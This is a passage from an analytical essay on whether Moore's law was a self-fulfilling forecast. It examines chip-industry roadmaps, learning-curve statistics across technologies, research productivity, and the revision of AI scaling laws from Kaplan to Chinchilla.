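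By 1995 Moore expected money to limit progress. Keeping up with the trend was becoming much more expensive, and his 1965 calculation had ignored the cost of factories. A typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel began in 1968, and he expected that to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The industry's revenue could not keep growing at a similar rate, because on its existing trend it would equal world economic output by the middle of the twenty-first century. He also doubted that conventional optics could draw lines much finer than 0.18 micrometres, although he admitted that he and others had once said the same about one micrometre. The American industry's official roadmap already included the 0.18-micrometre generation, and Moore used the roadmap to extend his graph of line widths to 2010.

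## What industry roadmaps show about coordination among chip makers

The roadmap that Moore used to extend his graph in 1995 listed technical targets and the year in which the industry had to meet each one. Such roadmaps record what firms expected at the time, so they are better evidence for testing MacKenzie's theory than Moore and Mead's later remarks.

### Why chip makers need a shared timetable

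Chip makers buy lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, from one group of suppliers, chemicals and wafers from another, and design software from a third. A machine that prints finer lines is useless without chemicals that can hold a finer pattern, instruments that can measure it, and a factory to house the machine. Each of these takes years to develop, so suppliers have to start work long before a chip maker places an order.

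Even design became a bottleneck. Engineers originally drew circuits by hand, so a chip with twice as many transistors needed about twice as many engineers. The blog post *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* estimates that without design software, chips would have stalled in the early 1980s at about 150,000 transistors.

The historian Cyrus Mody, writing in IEEE Spectrum, adds that chip makers increasingly left much of the long-range research to equipment suppliers, universities and governments. Fairchild and Intel kept their own researchers close to the factory floor, and Intel's success encouraged other firms to do the same. The suppliers, universities and governments could not see everything the others were doing, but they could still prepare for the same chip if they all knew which line width was due in which year.

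### How Japanese competition led to a roadmap

In the late 1970s, five Japanese electronics companies caught up with American memory makers, with help from a government research programme. The decisive contest was over 64-kilobit memory chips. Most American firms tried to introduce techniques they would need for the next generation and ran into delays, while Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. The cost of making memory falls quickly as output grows, so latecomers had high costs but had to match prices that the early firms had already driven down. By 1983, Japanese firms had about three-quarters of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

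American chip makers responded by forming SEMATECH, a research consortium partly funded by the federal government. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked there, describe its early planning in *International Technology Roadmaps*. About 20 planners from the future member companies led a series of workshops between June 1987 and March 1988. Because new machines took so long to develop, the lithography planners realised they had to decide quickly how to print lines 0.35 micrometres wide by 1993. They considered X-rays and other options but did not foresee that the industry would extend an existing optical method to that width, which it decided to do only in 1994. SEMATECH nevertheless demonstrated 0.35-micrometre technology on schedule, by the end of 1993.

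In 1991 a government advisory committee brought together nearly 100 people to examine whether American firms could produce chip features of 0.12 micrometres by 2000, roughly one generation ahead of existing forecasts. People in the industry generally thought this was possible but questioned whether the acceleration would be worth the money. Cost therefore seems to have limited the planned pace more than physics did at that point.

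The committee asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, to carry on the work. Moore chaired the association's technology committee. In November 1992, about 200 people met in Texas to agree on a 15-year roadmap. They also divided the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon among the parts of the manufacturing process, with 35 per cent going to lithography.

The planners updated the roadmap in 1994 and made Moore's law their central assumption, with complexity increasing fourfold every three years, or doubling every 18 months. Many experts doubted that the industry could keep this up for another 15 years. The planners kept the old rate anyway, partly because, as Spencer and Seidel report, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon". SEMATECH made the roadmap its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help decide which chip research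 to fund.

The policy had begun as a defence against Japanese competition, but in 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to take part. Together they produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), whose first full edition appeared in 1999.

### How the 2001 edition turned a rate into dates

The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) drew on 839 volunteer experts, including 445 from chip makers and 185 from suppliers of equipment and materials. They measured progress by the half-pitch of a DRAM chip, which is half the distance from one line to the next. The half-pitch was supposed to shrink to about 0.7 times its previous size in each new generation. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each component would then take up about half the area, and about twice as many would fit in the same space.

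The long-range targets follow almost mechanically. The experts expected 65 nanometres (0.065 micrometres) in 2007 and one new generation every three years after that:

65 × 0.7 = 45.5, so the target for 2010 was 45 nanometres

45.5 × 0.7 = 31.9, so the target for 2013 was 32 nanometres

31.9 × 0.7 = 22.3, so the target for 2016 was 22 nanometres

Smaller components alone would only double the capacity of a memory chip in three years, when the usual goal was to quadruple it. The 1992 roadmap shows where planners hoped to find the rest. Between 1992 and 1995, line widths were to fall from 0.5 to 0.35 micrometres and the area of a DRAM chip was to grow from 132 to 200 square millimetres. Better design had to supply whatever those two changes did not:

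4 (total) = 2.04 (finer lines) × 1.52 (larger chips) × 1.29 (better design)

This is the ETA10 designer's method applied to a whole industry.

A central committee set the main targets for the 2001 edition, and twelve working groups turned them into detailed requirements for lithography, materials, testing and so on. The committee described its targets as a "top-down business incentive" to counteract the groups' known tendency to be cautious, which comes close to admitting that it used the forecast to raise people's ambitions. It also linked the tables so that bringing a main target forward by a year would, by default, bring forward the requirements that depended on it.

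Colours in the roadmap's tables showed how realistic each number was. White meant that manufacturers knew a solution and were already refining it, yellow meant only that they knew one, and red meant that nobody knew of one they could manufacture. People in the industry called the point where the tables turned red the "Red Brick Wall". Kahng, a professor who worked on the roadmap, defined a red brick differently, as something that requires billions of dollars of research investment (Kahng, 2002). The roadmap's editors complained that some readers treated every number as certain to come true, whatever its colour.

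One of the hardest problems was the insulating layer inside each transistor, which was already less than 2 nanometres thick and leaked current, so for many purposes it could not get much thinner. The experts thought that chips for portable devices might be the first to need a different insulating material, by about 2005. The roadmap had identified the right problem, but when Intel put a new material into production in 2007, it was in processors for ordinary computers.

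The plan also depended on customer demand, which chip makers could not guarantee by agreeing among themselves. It assumed that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by about 25 per cent a year while the market grew by about 17 per cent a year. If prices fell as fast as costs, customers would have to buy 56 per cent more functions every year (1.17 ÷ 0.75 = 1.56).

### Investment budgets and mutual expectations

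A roadmap affects the pace of technology only if firms spend money because of it. In a 2007 article, the accounting scholars Peter Miller and Ted O'Leary studied how this worked at Intel. Earlier studies of capital budgeting, the process by which a firm decides on large investments, had usually looked at one firm assessing one project. Miller and O'Leary argued that Intel could not sensibly assess a new generation of factories this way, because the factories' value depended on what suppliers and other firms were investing in at the same time. They called Moore's law and the roadmaps "mediating instruments", meaning devices that connect what engineers think is possible with what investors will pay for.

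A calculation in the 2001 roadmap shows how much output a delay could eliminate. A factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month, with 430 chips on each and a yield of 70 per cent, produces about 6 million working chips a month. If one essential machine arrives three months late, the factory loses the output of 18 million chips while its other equipment stands idle. A manager who doubts that the machine will arrive on time therefore has good reason to postpone the factory. If enough managers do this, the machine's supplier loses the orders that would have paid for finishing it. When everyone believes the delivery date, managers no longer have this reason to postpone, and the supplier keeps the orders it needs to finish the machine.

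Firms may also use Moore's law to judge one another. *Cornelis Disco, Barend van der Meulen* (2009), a blog post named after two Dutch scholars of technology, reproduces a passage about this. The wording may be van Lente and Rip's, since they contributed a chapter to a book that Disco and van der Meulen edited. According to the passage, laboratories compare their work with what the law predicts and work harder when they risk falling short. Firms use the law to decide which products to develop, and governments subsidize their own firms to keep them from falling behind. This is a plausible description of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it gives no example of a laboratory that changed its plans. Miller and O'Leary's study is better evidence because it examines decisions at a particular firm.

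The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress. As Mody explains the comparison, the industry's leading institutions agreed to maintain the law because it helped them coordinate. The analogy fits the deliberate side of the roadmaps, although firms faced no legal penalty for missing a target. Mody puts more weight on collective behaviour, arguing that even the chief executives of chip companies feel bound by the law because they believe their competitors and collaborators are. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues instead that the pace is inherent in the materials and that people can do little to change it.

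### Whether firms would have kept the same pace anyway

Fear of losing customers might have produced the same trend without any roadmap. The first company to halve the size of a transistor could make about twice as many processors from each wafer, and could charge more for them because they also ran faster. Japanese companies had already beaten slower rivals in the market for 64-kilobit memory. The density of memory chips had also been doubling about every 26 months since the late 1970s, more than ten years before the first national roadmap, so the roadmaps cannot have started the trend. *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (Schaller, 2001) reasonably treats them as one part of a broader industrial arrangement.

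In the late 1990s, chip makers moved well ahead of the dates published in the roadmaps, which suggests that the roadmaps did not control the pace. The table compares the dates in three roadmaps with the years when foundries, which make chips for other companies, began mass production.

| Line width or half-pitch (nanometres) | 1992 roadmap | 1994 roadmap | 2001 roadmap | Foundry production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
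| 180 | 2001 | 2001 | – | – |
| 130 | 2004 (as 120) | 2004 | 2001 | – |
| 100 | 2007 | 2007 | 2003 | – |
| 90 | – | – | 2004 | 2004 |
| 70 | – | 2010 | 2006 | – |
| 65 | – | – | 2007 | 2006 |
| 45 | – | – | 2010 | 2009 (as 40) |
| 32 | – | – | 2013 | 2011 (as 28) |
| 22 | – | – | 2016 | 2014 (as 20) |

The roadmap dates come from Spencer and Seidel and the ITRS, and the production dates come from *Moore's law was a socially constructed project*. The last few rows are the least reliable because chip generation names gradually stopped corresponding to any measurement on the chip.

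Between the 1994 and 2001 editions, planners brought the 130-nanometre generation forward by three years and the 100-nanometre generation by four. Firms were introducing a new generation about every two years instead of every three. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics & Glossary* (2000) explains that planners had to revise the 1999 tables within a year because the technology was advancing so rapidly. Firms would also reach the unsolved problems of the Red Brick Wall sooner, in 2003 instead of 2005.

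Chip makers overtook the roadmap, which is strong evidence that they didn't simply obey its schedule, but weaker evidence that the schedule made no difference. Every firm can see from a published date what it has to beat, and a firm planning to arrive a year early can see which suppliers it must hurry. The roadmap may therefore have helped firms to overtake it. Distinguishing this effect from ordinary rivalry would require a similar industry without a roadmap, and there wasn't one.

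The targets that firms missed are more revealing, because they show that shared expectations helped only where engineers could find a way to meet them. According to Kahng, the 2001 roadmap had the clock frequency of processors, the number of steps they perform each second, doubling about every three years until 2010, an eightfold increase. Instead, clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as the magazine Asterisk reports. Faster chips give off more heat, and engineers could not remove it cheaply enough. The industry had strong commercial reasons to meet the frequency forecast, which appeared in the same roadmap as the forecast for line widths.

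Wafer size shows the opposite failure. Larger wafers hold more chips, but a chip maker can adopt them only if all its equipment suppliers do too. The 1994 roadmap settled on wafers 300 millimetres across, which the industry eventually adopted. In 2001 the experts expected the next size to be 450 millimetres, with 2.25 times the area, but warned that nobody knew whether manufacturers could make them at a reasonable cost. Firms spent years on the idea and then gave it up, and putting the new size on the roadmap did not persuade enough of them that it would be profitable. The most advanced factories still use 300-millimetre wafers.

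### The end of the international roadmap and the state of the trend

The last edition of the ITRS came out in 2016. The engineering society IEEE sponsors its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which covers whole computing systems as well as chips. Foundries did not slow down immediately. They started mass production of the 16-nanometre generation in 2015, 10 nanometres in 2017, 7 in 2018 and 5 in 2020. Intel, the company most closely associated with Moore's law, had planned 10-nanometre chips for about 2016, but problems with its manufacturing process kept it from shipping them in large numbers until 2019.

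By 2026 chips were still becoming denser, but much more slowly than Moore's law implies. TSMC, the largest foundry, began mass production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. For a chip that mixes logic, memory and analogue circuits, it advertises about 15 per cent more transistors in the same area than in the previous generation. At that rate, density would take about five generations to double.

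Moore's original argument was about cost, and the cost trend had weakened earlier. An Asterisk article from about 2023 cites estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation, and later rose. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* gives more favourable estimates, in which a foundry in 2020 would have charged $453 for a certain chip made at 28 nanometres, $233 for its equivalent at 7 nanometres and $238 at 5 nanometres. Both sets of estimates are uncertain because foundries rarely publish their prices, and they disagree about when the savings ended. Neither suggests that the newest generations made transistors much cheaper.

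The same figures make a recovery look unlikely. A wafer cost 82 per cent more at 5 nanometres than at 7. The 2-nanometre generation fits only 15 per cent more transistors in the same area, so it lowers the cost per transistor only if a wafer costs less than 15 per cent more to make. Customers may still pay extra for chips that are faster or use less power, so demand for smaller transistors could continue even if they stop getting cheaper.

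Rising costs have also driven most firms out of leading-edge chipmaking. The equipment and buildings needed to process one wafer a year cost about $4,600 for the 90-nanometre generation and $16,700 for the 5-nanometre generation. By the end of 2025, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were manufacturing the most advanced processors. Suppliers can ask each of these three customers what it needs and when, so a public timetable is less useful than it was when hundreds of experts had to agree on one. But if one of the three drops out, suppliers lose a large share of the orders that pay for the next generation of machines.

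## What statistics across many technologies show

Costs fell fairly steadily for years in some industries that had neither a famous law like Moore's nor a national roadmap like the one chip makers had from 1992. They fell by about 11 per cent a year for polyester fibre and 3 or 4 per cent a year for Japanese beer. The smoothness of Moore's law is therefore poor evidence that a forecast produced it.

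### Steady progress without a plan

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting costs, using cost and production records for 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. Most of the technologies were in chemicals, computer hardware and energy. One formula was Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Another was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced.

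They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data up to some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Wright's law did best, with the fixed annual decline close behind. The forecasts were useful but far from exact. From data up to 2009, the fixed annual decline put electricity from home solar panels at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 it gave 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

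Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked more closely at how such errors grow. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and based each one on only the five most recent annual changes in cost. In their simplest model, the expected squared error is proportional to:

years ahead + (years ahead)² ÷ number of past changes used

Forecast errors come from random shocks that accumulate over time and from misjudging the trend. When the trend is estimated from five past changes, the typical error ten years ahead should be five times the error one year ahead. The actual errors grew roughly as predicted but were larger, because one year's shock tended to carry over into the next. More than 11 years ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

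Both studies drew mainly on the same database at the Santa Fe Institute, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The database also over-represents successful technologies. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of unbroken records, which excluded products that failed sooner. Much of the data comes from cost curves that other researchers had already published, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that this is not a representative sample.

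Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. A few of the 13 may still have been improving. Brazilian ethanol, for example, became about 5 per cent cheaper a year on average, but too erratically for the decline to be statistically significant.

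Nuclear power is the most interesting of the 13 because so many people believed in it, yet confident forecasts did not make it cheap. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Its cost generally rose two- or threefold, while the price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

The evidence therefore suggests that an industry can progress steadily without a famous forecast, and that a confident forecast is not enough to produce steady progress. It is weaker evidence against the idea that expectations matter, because annual prices do not show why each firm cut its costs.

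### How a learning curve produces a trend over time

Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build each aircraft fell by the same fraction with every doubling of cumulative output. The 2016 paper *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* explains that workers had gained experience and better tools, and notes that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design.

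*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) suggests that learning curves have their shape because learners soon master common situations, but rare ones keep appearing in a complex activity. Each further improvement therefore takes much more practice than the last. The paper compares an engineer planning a language model's training to Wright, with text in place of aircraft.

A learning curve contains no dates, but it produces a steady trend over time if production grows steadily. Wright's law says:

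cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

Here *a* is a constant and *w* measures how strongly cost responds to experience. If production grows at a steady rate *g*, cumulative production grows at the same rate:

cumulative production = *Z* × e^(*g* × *t*)

where *Z* is the starting amount and *t* is time in years. Putting the second formula into the first gives:

cost = *a* × *Z*^(−*w*) × e^(−*w* × *g* × *t*)

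Only the last term changes over time, so cost falls at the annual rate *w* × *g*. The exponent *w* determines how much cost falls with each doubling of production, and may depend largely on the technology. The growth rate *g* is the input path, which depends on what customers, investors and governments do.

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate *w* at 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23 per cent. Cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318, or 37 per cent a year. Multiplying *w* by that rate gives 0.121, a fall in cost of about 11 per cent a year. The table shows the same calculation for other products, with the estimates converted to percentages.

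| Product | Growth in cumulative production, per year | Fall in cost per doubling | Annual fall in cost from *w* × *g* | Actual annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Beer (Japan) | 16% | 15% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Primary aluminium | 10% | 13% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

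The close match in most rows is less impressive than it looks, because *w* comes from the same records as the actual fall in cost. If production grew at exactly the same rate every year, the two columns would have to agree. They differ most for wind turbines, whose production grew erratically. The match does show that production of most of these goods grew very steadily, which is why Wright's law and a fixed annual decline forecast their costs about equally well.

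The two laws make different predictions when production growth changes. If solar production had grown at half the rate, with the same *w*, costs would have fallen by about 6 per cent a year instead of 11, and after ten years a module would have cost 55 per cent of its original price rather than 30 per cent.

Cumulative production had been doubling every 2.2 years. If manufacturers stopped expanding and made the same number of modules every year, the next three doublings would take 3.1, 6.3 and 12.6 years. Each would still cut the cost by 23 per cent, but the cost would fall more and more slowly over time. Under the fixed annual decline, it would keep falling by the same percentage each year.

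Nagy and colleagues could not test which prediction was right, because their database had too few products whose output had grown unsteadily. They also tried a formula that combined learning with a time trend. It fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

### Whether production causes the savings

The calculation so far assumes that making more of a product lowers its cost. But lower costs can also increase production, because people buy more when prices fall. If research elsewhere cut a product's cost by 10 per cent a year, and customers responded by buying enough for cumulative production to grow by 30 per cent a year, cumulative production would double every 2.6 years and cost would fall by 24 per cent with each doubling. An analyst would find a learning curve almost identical to the one for solar modules, even though production had contributed nothing to the fall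 in cost.

The Second World War offers a way around this problem, because the US government bought aircraft and ships to win the war, not because they had become cheaper. Production also rose and then fell, so cumulative production and time were less closely correlated than usual, according to INET Oxford's summary of the research. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses a large collection of wartime records and attributes about half the fall in costs to production experience and about half to a time trend unrelated to it.

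This is much better evidence that supplying more of an input can lower costs than a peacetime learning curve is. It also suggests that simple learning curves can exaggerate the effect. If the same split held for solar modules, doubling the growth rate of production would have raised the annual fall in cost from 11 per cent to about 17 per cent, whereas the full curve implies 21 or 22 per cent. The split may be different in peacetime. The other half of the improvement was not automatic either, because a "time trend" includes whatever engineers learned in laboratories and other factories.

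A learning curve may also partly measure expectations. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, who studied a large chemical producer and argued that production experience mattered because it raised the firm's expectations of future production. A firm that expects to make more of a product gains more from each improvement, so it has more reason to spend money on research. In that case, *w* depends partly on how managers respond to a growing market as well as on the technology itself.

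*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) raises a similar question about countries. It compares four ways of forecasting the costs of solar power other than the panels. One ties every country's costs to worldwide deployment. Two apply Wright's law to each country's own deployment, one with the same exponent for every country and the other with an exponent that can vary by country. The fourth uses only time. If the exponent varies between countries for the same equipment, national institutions such as permitting rules and installer training are obvious places to look for the reason.

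Wright's law also has exceptions. Funk and Magee found that some technologies improved considerably before anyone produced much of them, presumably because of research, which cumulative production does not measure.

### The research it took to keep chips doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the research behind Moore's law directly. Their accounting is simple:

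growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They treated the number of transistors on a chip as growing by a constant 35 per cent a year, or doubling every two years. They measured research effort by adding up the research budgets of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the average wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, not a headcount. A laboratory that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

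By this calculation, the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its original level, a decline of 6.8 per cent a year.

At 2014's research productivity, the research effort of 1971 would have increased transistor counts by only about 2 per cent a year, doubling them every 36 years. That overstates how much the trend would have slowed if research budgets had stayed flat. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast, as researchers used up the easier ideas. A smaller workforce would have used them up more slowly. Even so, transistor counts probably could not have kept doubling every two years without a large increase in research.

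The figure of 18 depends on which research is counted. Intel increasingly patented things other than semiconductors, so Bloom and colleagues also tried counting only a share of each firm's research budget, equal to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors. Their industry-wide estimates range from an 8-fold to a 26-fold increase. The increase for Intel alone is 347-fold, but this is a poor guide to the industry, since Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that missing records from early firms would make the increase look too large, and they tried to avoid this by including companies that have since disappeared.

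Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a different objection, questioning why anyone should expect a constant number of researchers to keep doubling an ever larger quantity. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was at the start, and one more doubling adds as much density as all the previous ones together. Measured by density added, each researcher achieves vastly more than in 1971. This is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but Moore's law concerns percentage growth, and keeping that constant took far more research.

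Research productivity has fallen outside the chip industry too. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and that it fell at more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined. Farmers had no equivalent of Moore's law, so a famous forecast can't be the only reason people keep increasing their research to sustain a trend. Bloom and colleagues remark that chip research programmes often treated the next doubling as a target, but the spending figures would look the same if chipmakers had simply reinvested a share of their rising revenue.

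### The curve that pointed to spaceflight

Kevin Kelly draws the opposite conclusion from steady curves. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his blog, The Technium, he argues that the curves come mainly from the technology and that people can change their slope but not their direction.

His most striking example comes from 1953, when the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest aircraft in each year. The Wright brothers flew at 6.8 kilometres an hour in 1903 and at 60 in 1905, and by 1953 the record was 1,215. According to a book by Damien Broderick that Kelly quotes, the curve implied that a machine could reach orbital speed within four years and that people could go to the Moon soon afterwards, which hardly anybody expected. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969.

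But the speeds Kelly gives do not lead to that date. Between 1905 and 1953 the record rose about twentyfold, or 6.5 per cent a year. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 28,000 kilometres an hour, 23 times the 1953 record. At that growth rate, the record would have reached orbital speed in about 2003. The Air Force must have drawn a steeper curve, perhaps by including rockets, and the predicted date then depends heavily on which machines are plotted.

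The Soviet engineers did not need an American chart, which supports Kelly's view that the forecast did not cause Sputnik. But their rocket was a modified intercontinental missile, and military demand explains its timing at least as well as a curve of aircraft speeds does. Broderick also made the Moon landing conditional on the government's willingness to pay for it. Aircraft stopped following the curve, and today's airliners fly more slowly than the record-holder of 1953.

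Kelly's stronger argument is that some trends began before anyone had noticed them. The storage density of magnetic disks was growing exponentially from 1956, nine years before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for the curves. A public forecast cannot have started either trend, although engineers could still have been setting targets based on the progress they saw.

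He also asks why solar panels did not improve as quickly as chips if belief was all it took, since investors and customers would have welcomed faster improvement. He thought solar prices were not falling exponentially, but in Farmer and Lafond's data they fell by an average of about 10 per cent a year from 1980. Transistor costs did fall faster, at about four times the rate of solar costs. In the learning-curve calculation, a larger *w* accounts for a factor of 2.2 and faster growth in production for a factor of 1.8. Belief might have influenced the growth in production, but it is much harder to see how it could have produced all of the difference in *w*.

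Kelly's own examples show how much the rate of improvement can depend on institutions. The cost of carrying data over telephone networks halved every 79 months until the United States deregulated the industry in about 1993, and every 12 months after fibre-optic cables and competition arrived. IBM, which owned the main patents on disk drives, increased their density by about 25 per cent a year for 35 years, a rate that kept its profits comfortable. Smaller rivals then began to improve faster, and in 1990 IBM ordered its engineers to achieve 60 per cent a year. By the late 1990s the rate was above 100 per cent. The density figures alone show a straight line that bent upwards in about 1990, and an analyst would need evidence from inside IBM to learn that managers had set both rates, and why.

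## What training experiments show about AI scaling laws

AI researchers can repeat a training run with more or less of each input, whereas nobody can rerun the history of disk drives with a different research budget. AI scaling laws are therefore better evidence than a cost curve of whether increasing an input reliably leads to improvement.

### How researchers measure a scaling law

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers measure the model's prediction error, or loss, from the probability it gave to each token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent (e^−2). Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.

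The main inputs are the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens *D*. Together they determine the training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model can be trained on fewer tokens. Researchers therefore choose a budget, train models of several sizes, each with that budget, and record their losses. The smallest models can't learn enough from the text and the largest are trained on too little of it, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. After repeating this for several budgets, they fit a curve through the best results and extend it to budgets so large that they can train only one model.

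Extrapolating a scaling curve can work well over a modest distance. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies models whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses. A curve fitted to runs of up to 10^19 operations predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run ten times as large, and the measured loss was 2.76.

### The first recipe

The first widely used scaling laws for language models came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly at the AI company OpenAI. The team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, which means that each doubling of an input, such as parameters or data, cut it by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters, with enough data, cut it by about 5 per cent. Changing the ratio of a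 model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. The team compared its formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules.

The formulas also implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The team wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

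Developers went on to build such models. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. The sizes and token counts in the table come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the last model, Chinchilla, to test a different recipe.

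| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Kaplan and colleagues expected their own trends to break down. Their recipe increased training data so slowly as compute grew that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that amount of data could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Within two years, the language model Gopher had been trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations, close to that estimate.

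### The second recipe and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that size and data should grow equally, so ten times as much compute should pay for a model about 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as many tokens. Two of their three methods located the best model size for each budget. The third fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

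*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training. These two terms make up the reducible error, which more compute can remove.

The published values were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on 240 of the runs from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula.

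| Fit | *E* | *A* | *B* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The original values implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20, which agreed with its other two methods. The paper also reported the rate at which the best model size grows with compute, with a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of its lead authors explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse.

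The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the mistake changed the equation more than the recommendation. A later check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), found that the range of uncertainty should have been more than forty times as wide, but confirmed that model size and training data should grow about equally.

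### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. With the corrected values, the formula gives these reducible errors:

Gopher: 0.05 (limited size) + 0.13 (limited training) = 0.18

Chinchilla: 0.08 (limited size) + 0.08 (limited training) = 0.16

Most of Gopher's reducible error came from having too little training data, which extra parameters could not fix. Calculated from unrounded figures, changing the training recipe cuts the reducible error by 14 per cent. Scaling up would take roughly twice as much compute to achieve the same cut.

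Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0, doing better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. Expert forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. DeepMind had only two comparable models of this size, and it trained Chinchilla with an improved optimisation method that had also helped a much smaller model, so some of the gain may not have come from the recipe. But Porian and colleagues note that later models also did better under the second recipe than under the first.

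They also used more than 900 training runs to work out why the first recipe was wrong. They started by reproducing a result from Kaplan and colleagues, who had found, before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates), that the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.88. The reproduction, on one dataset, gave an exponent of 0.84. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, reduced it to 0.71. The omission made little difference for large models but understated the computation needed for the smallest ones by up to 90 per cent.

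The first team had also raised the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, too gradually for small models, which needed extra tokens to complete this warm-up. Shortening it reduced the exponent to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way the first team lowered the learning rate later in training, but correcting that made little difference. Choosing the batch size and other settings separately for each model size brought the exponent down to 0.50, matching the DeepMind result.

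The advice to build enormous models therefore came largely from mistakes in training small ones. Those mistakes skewed the fitted curve, which was then extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

### A belief that shaped models without coming true

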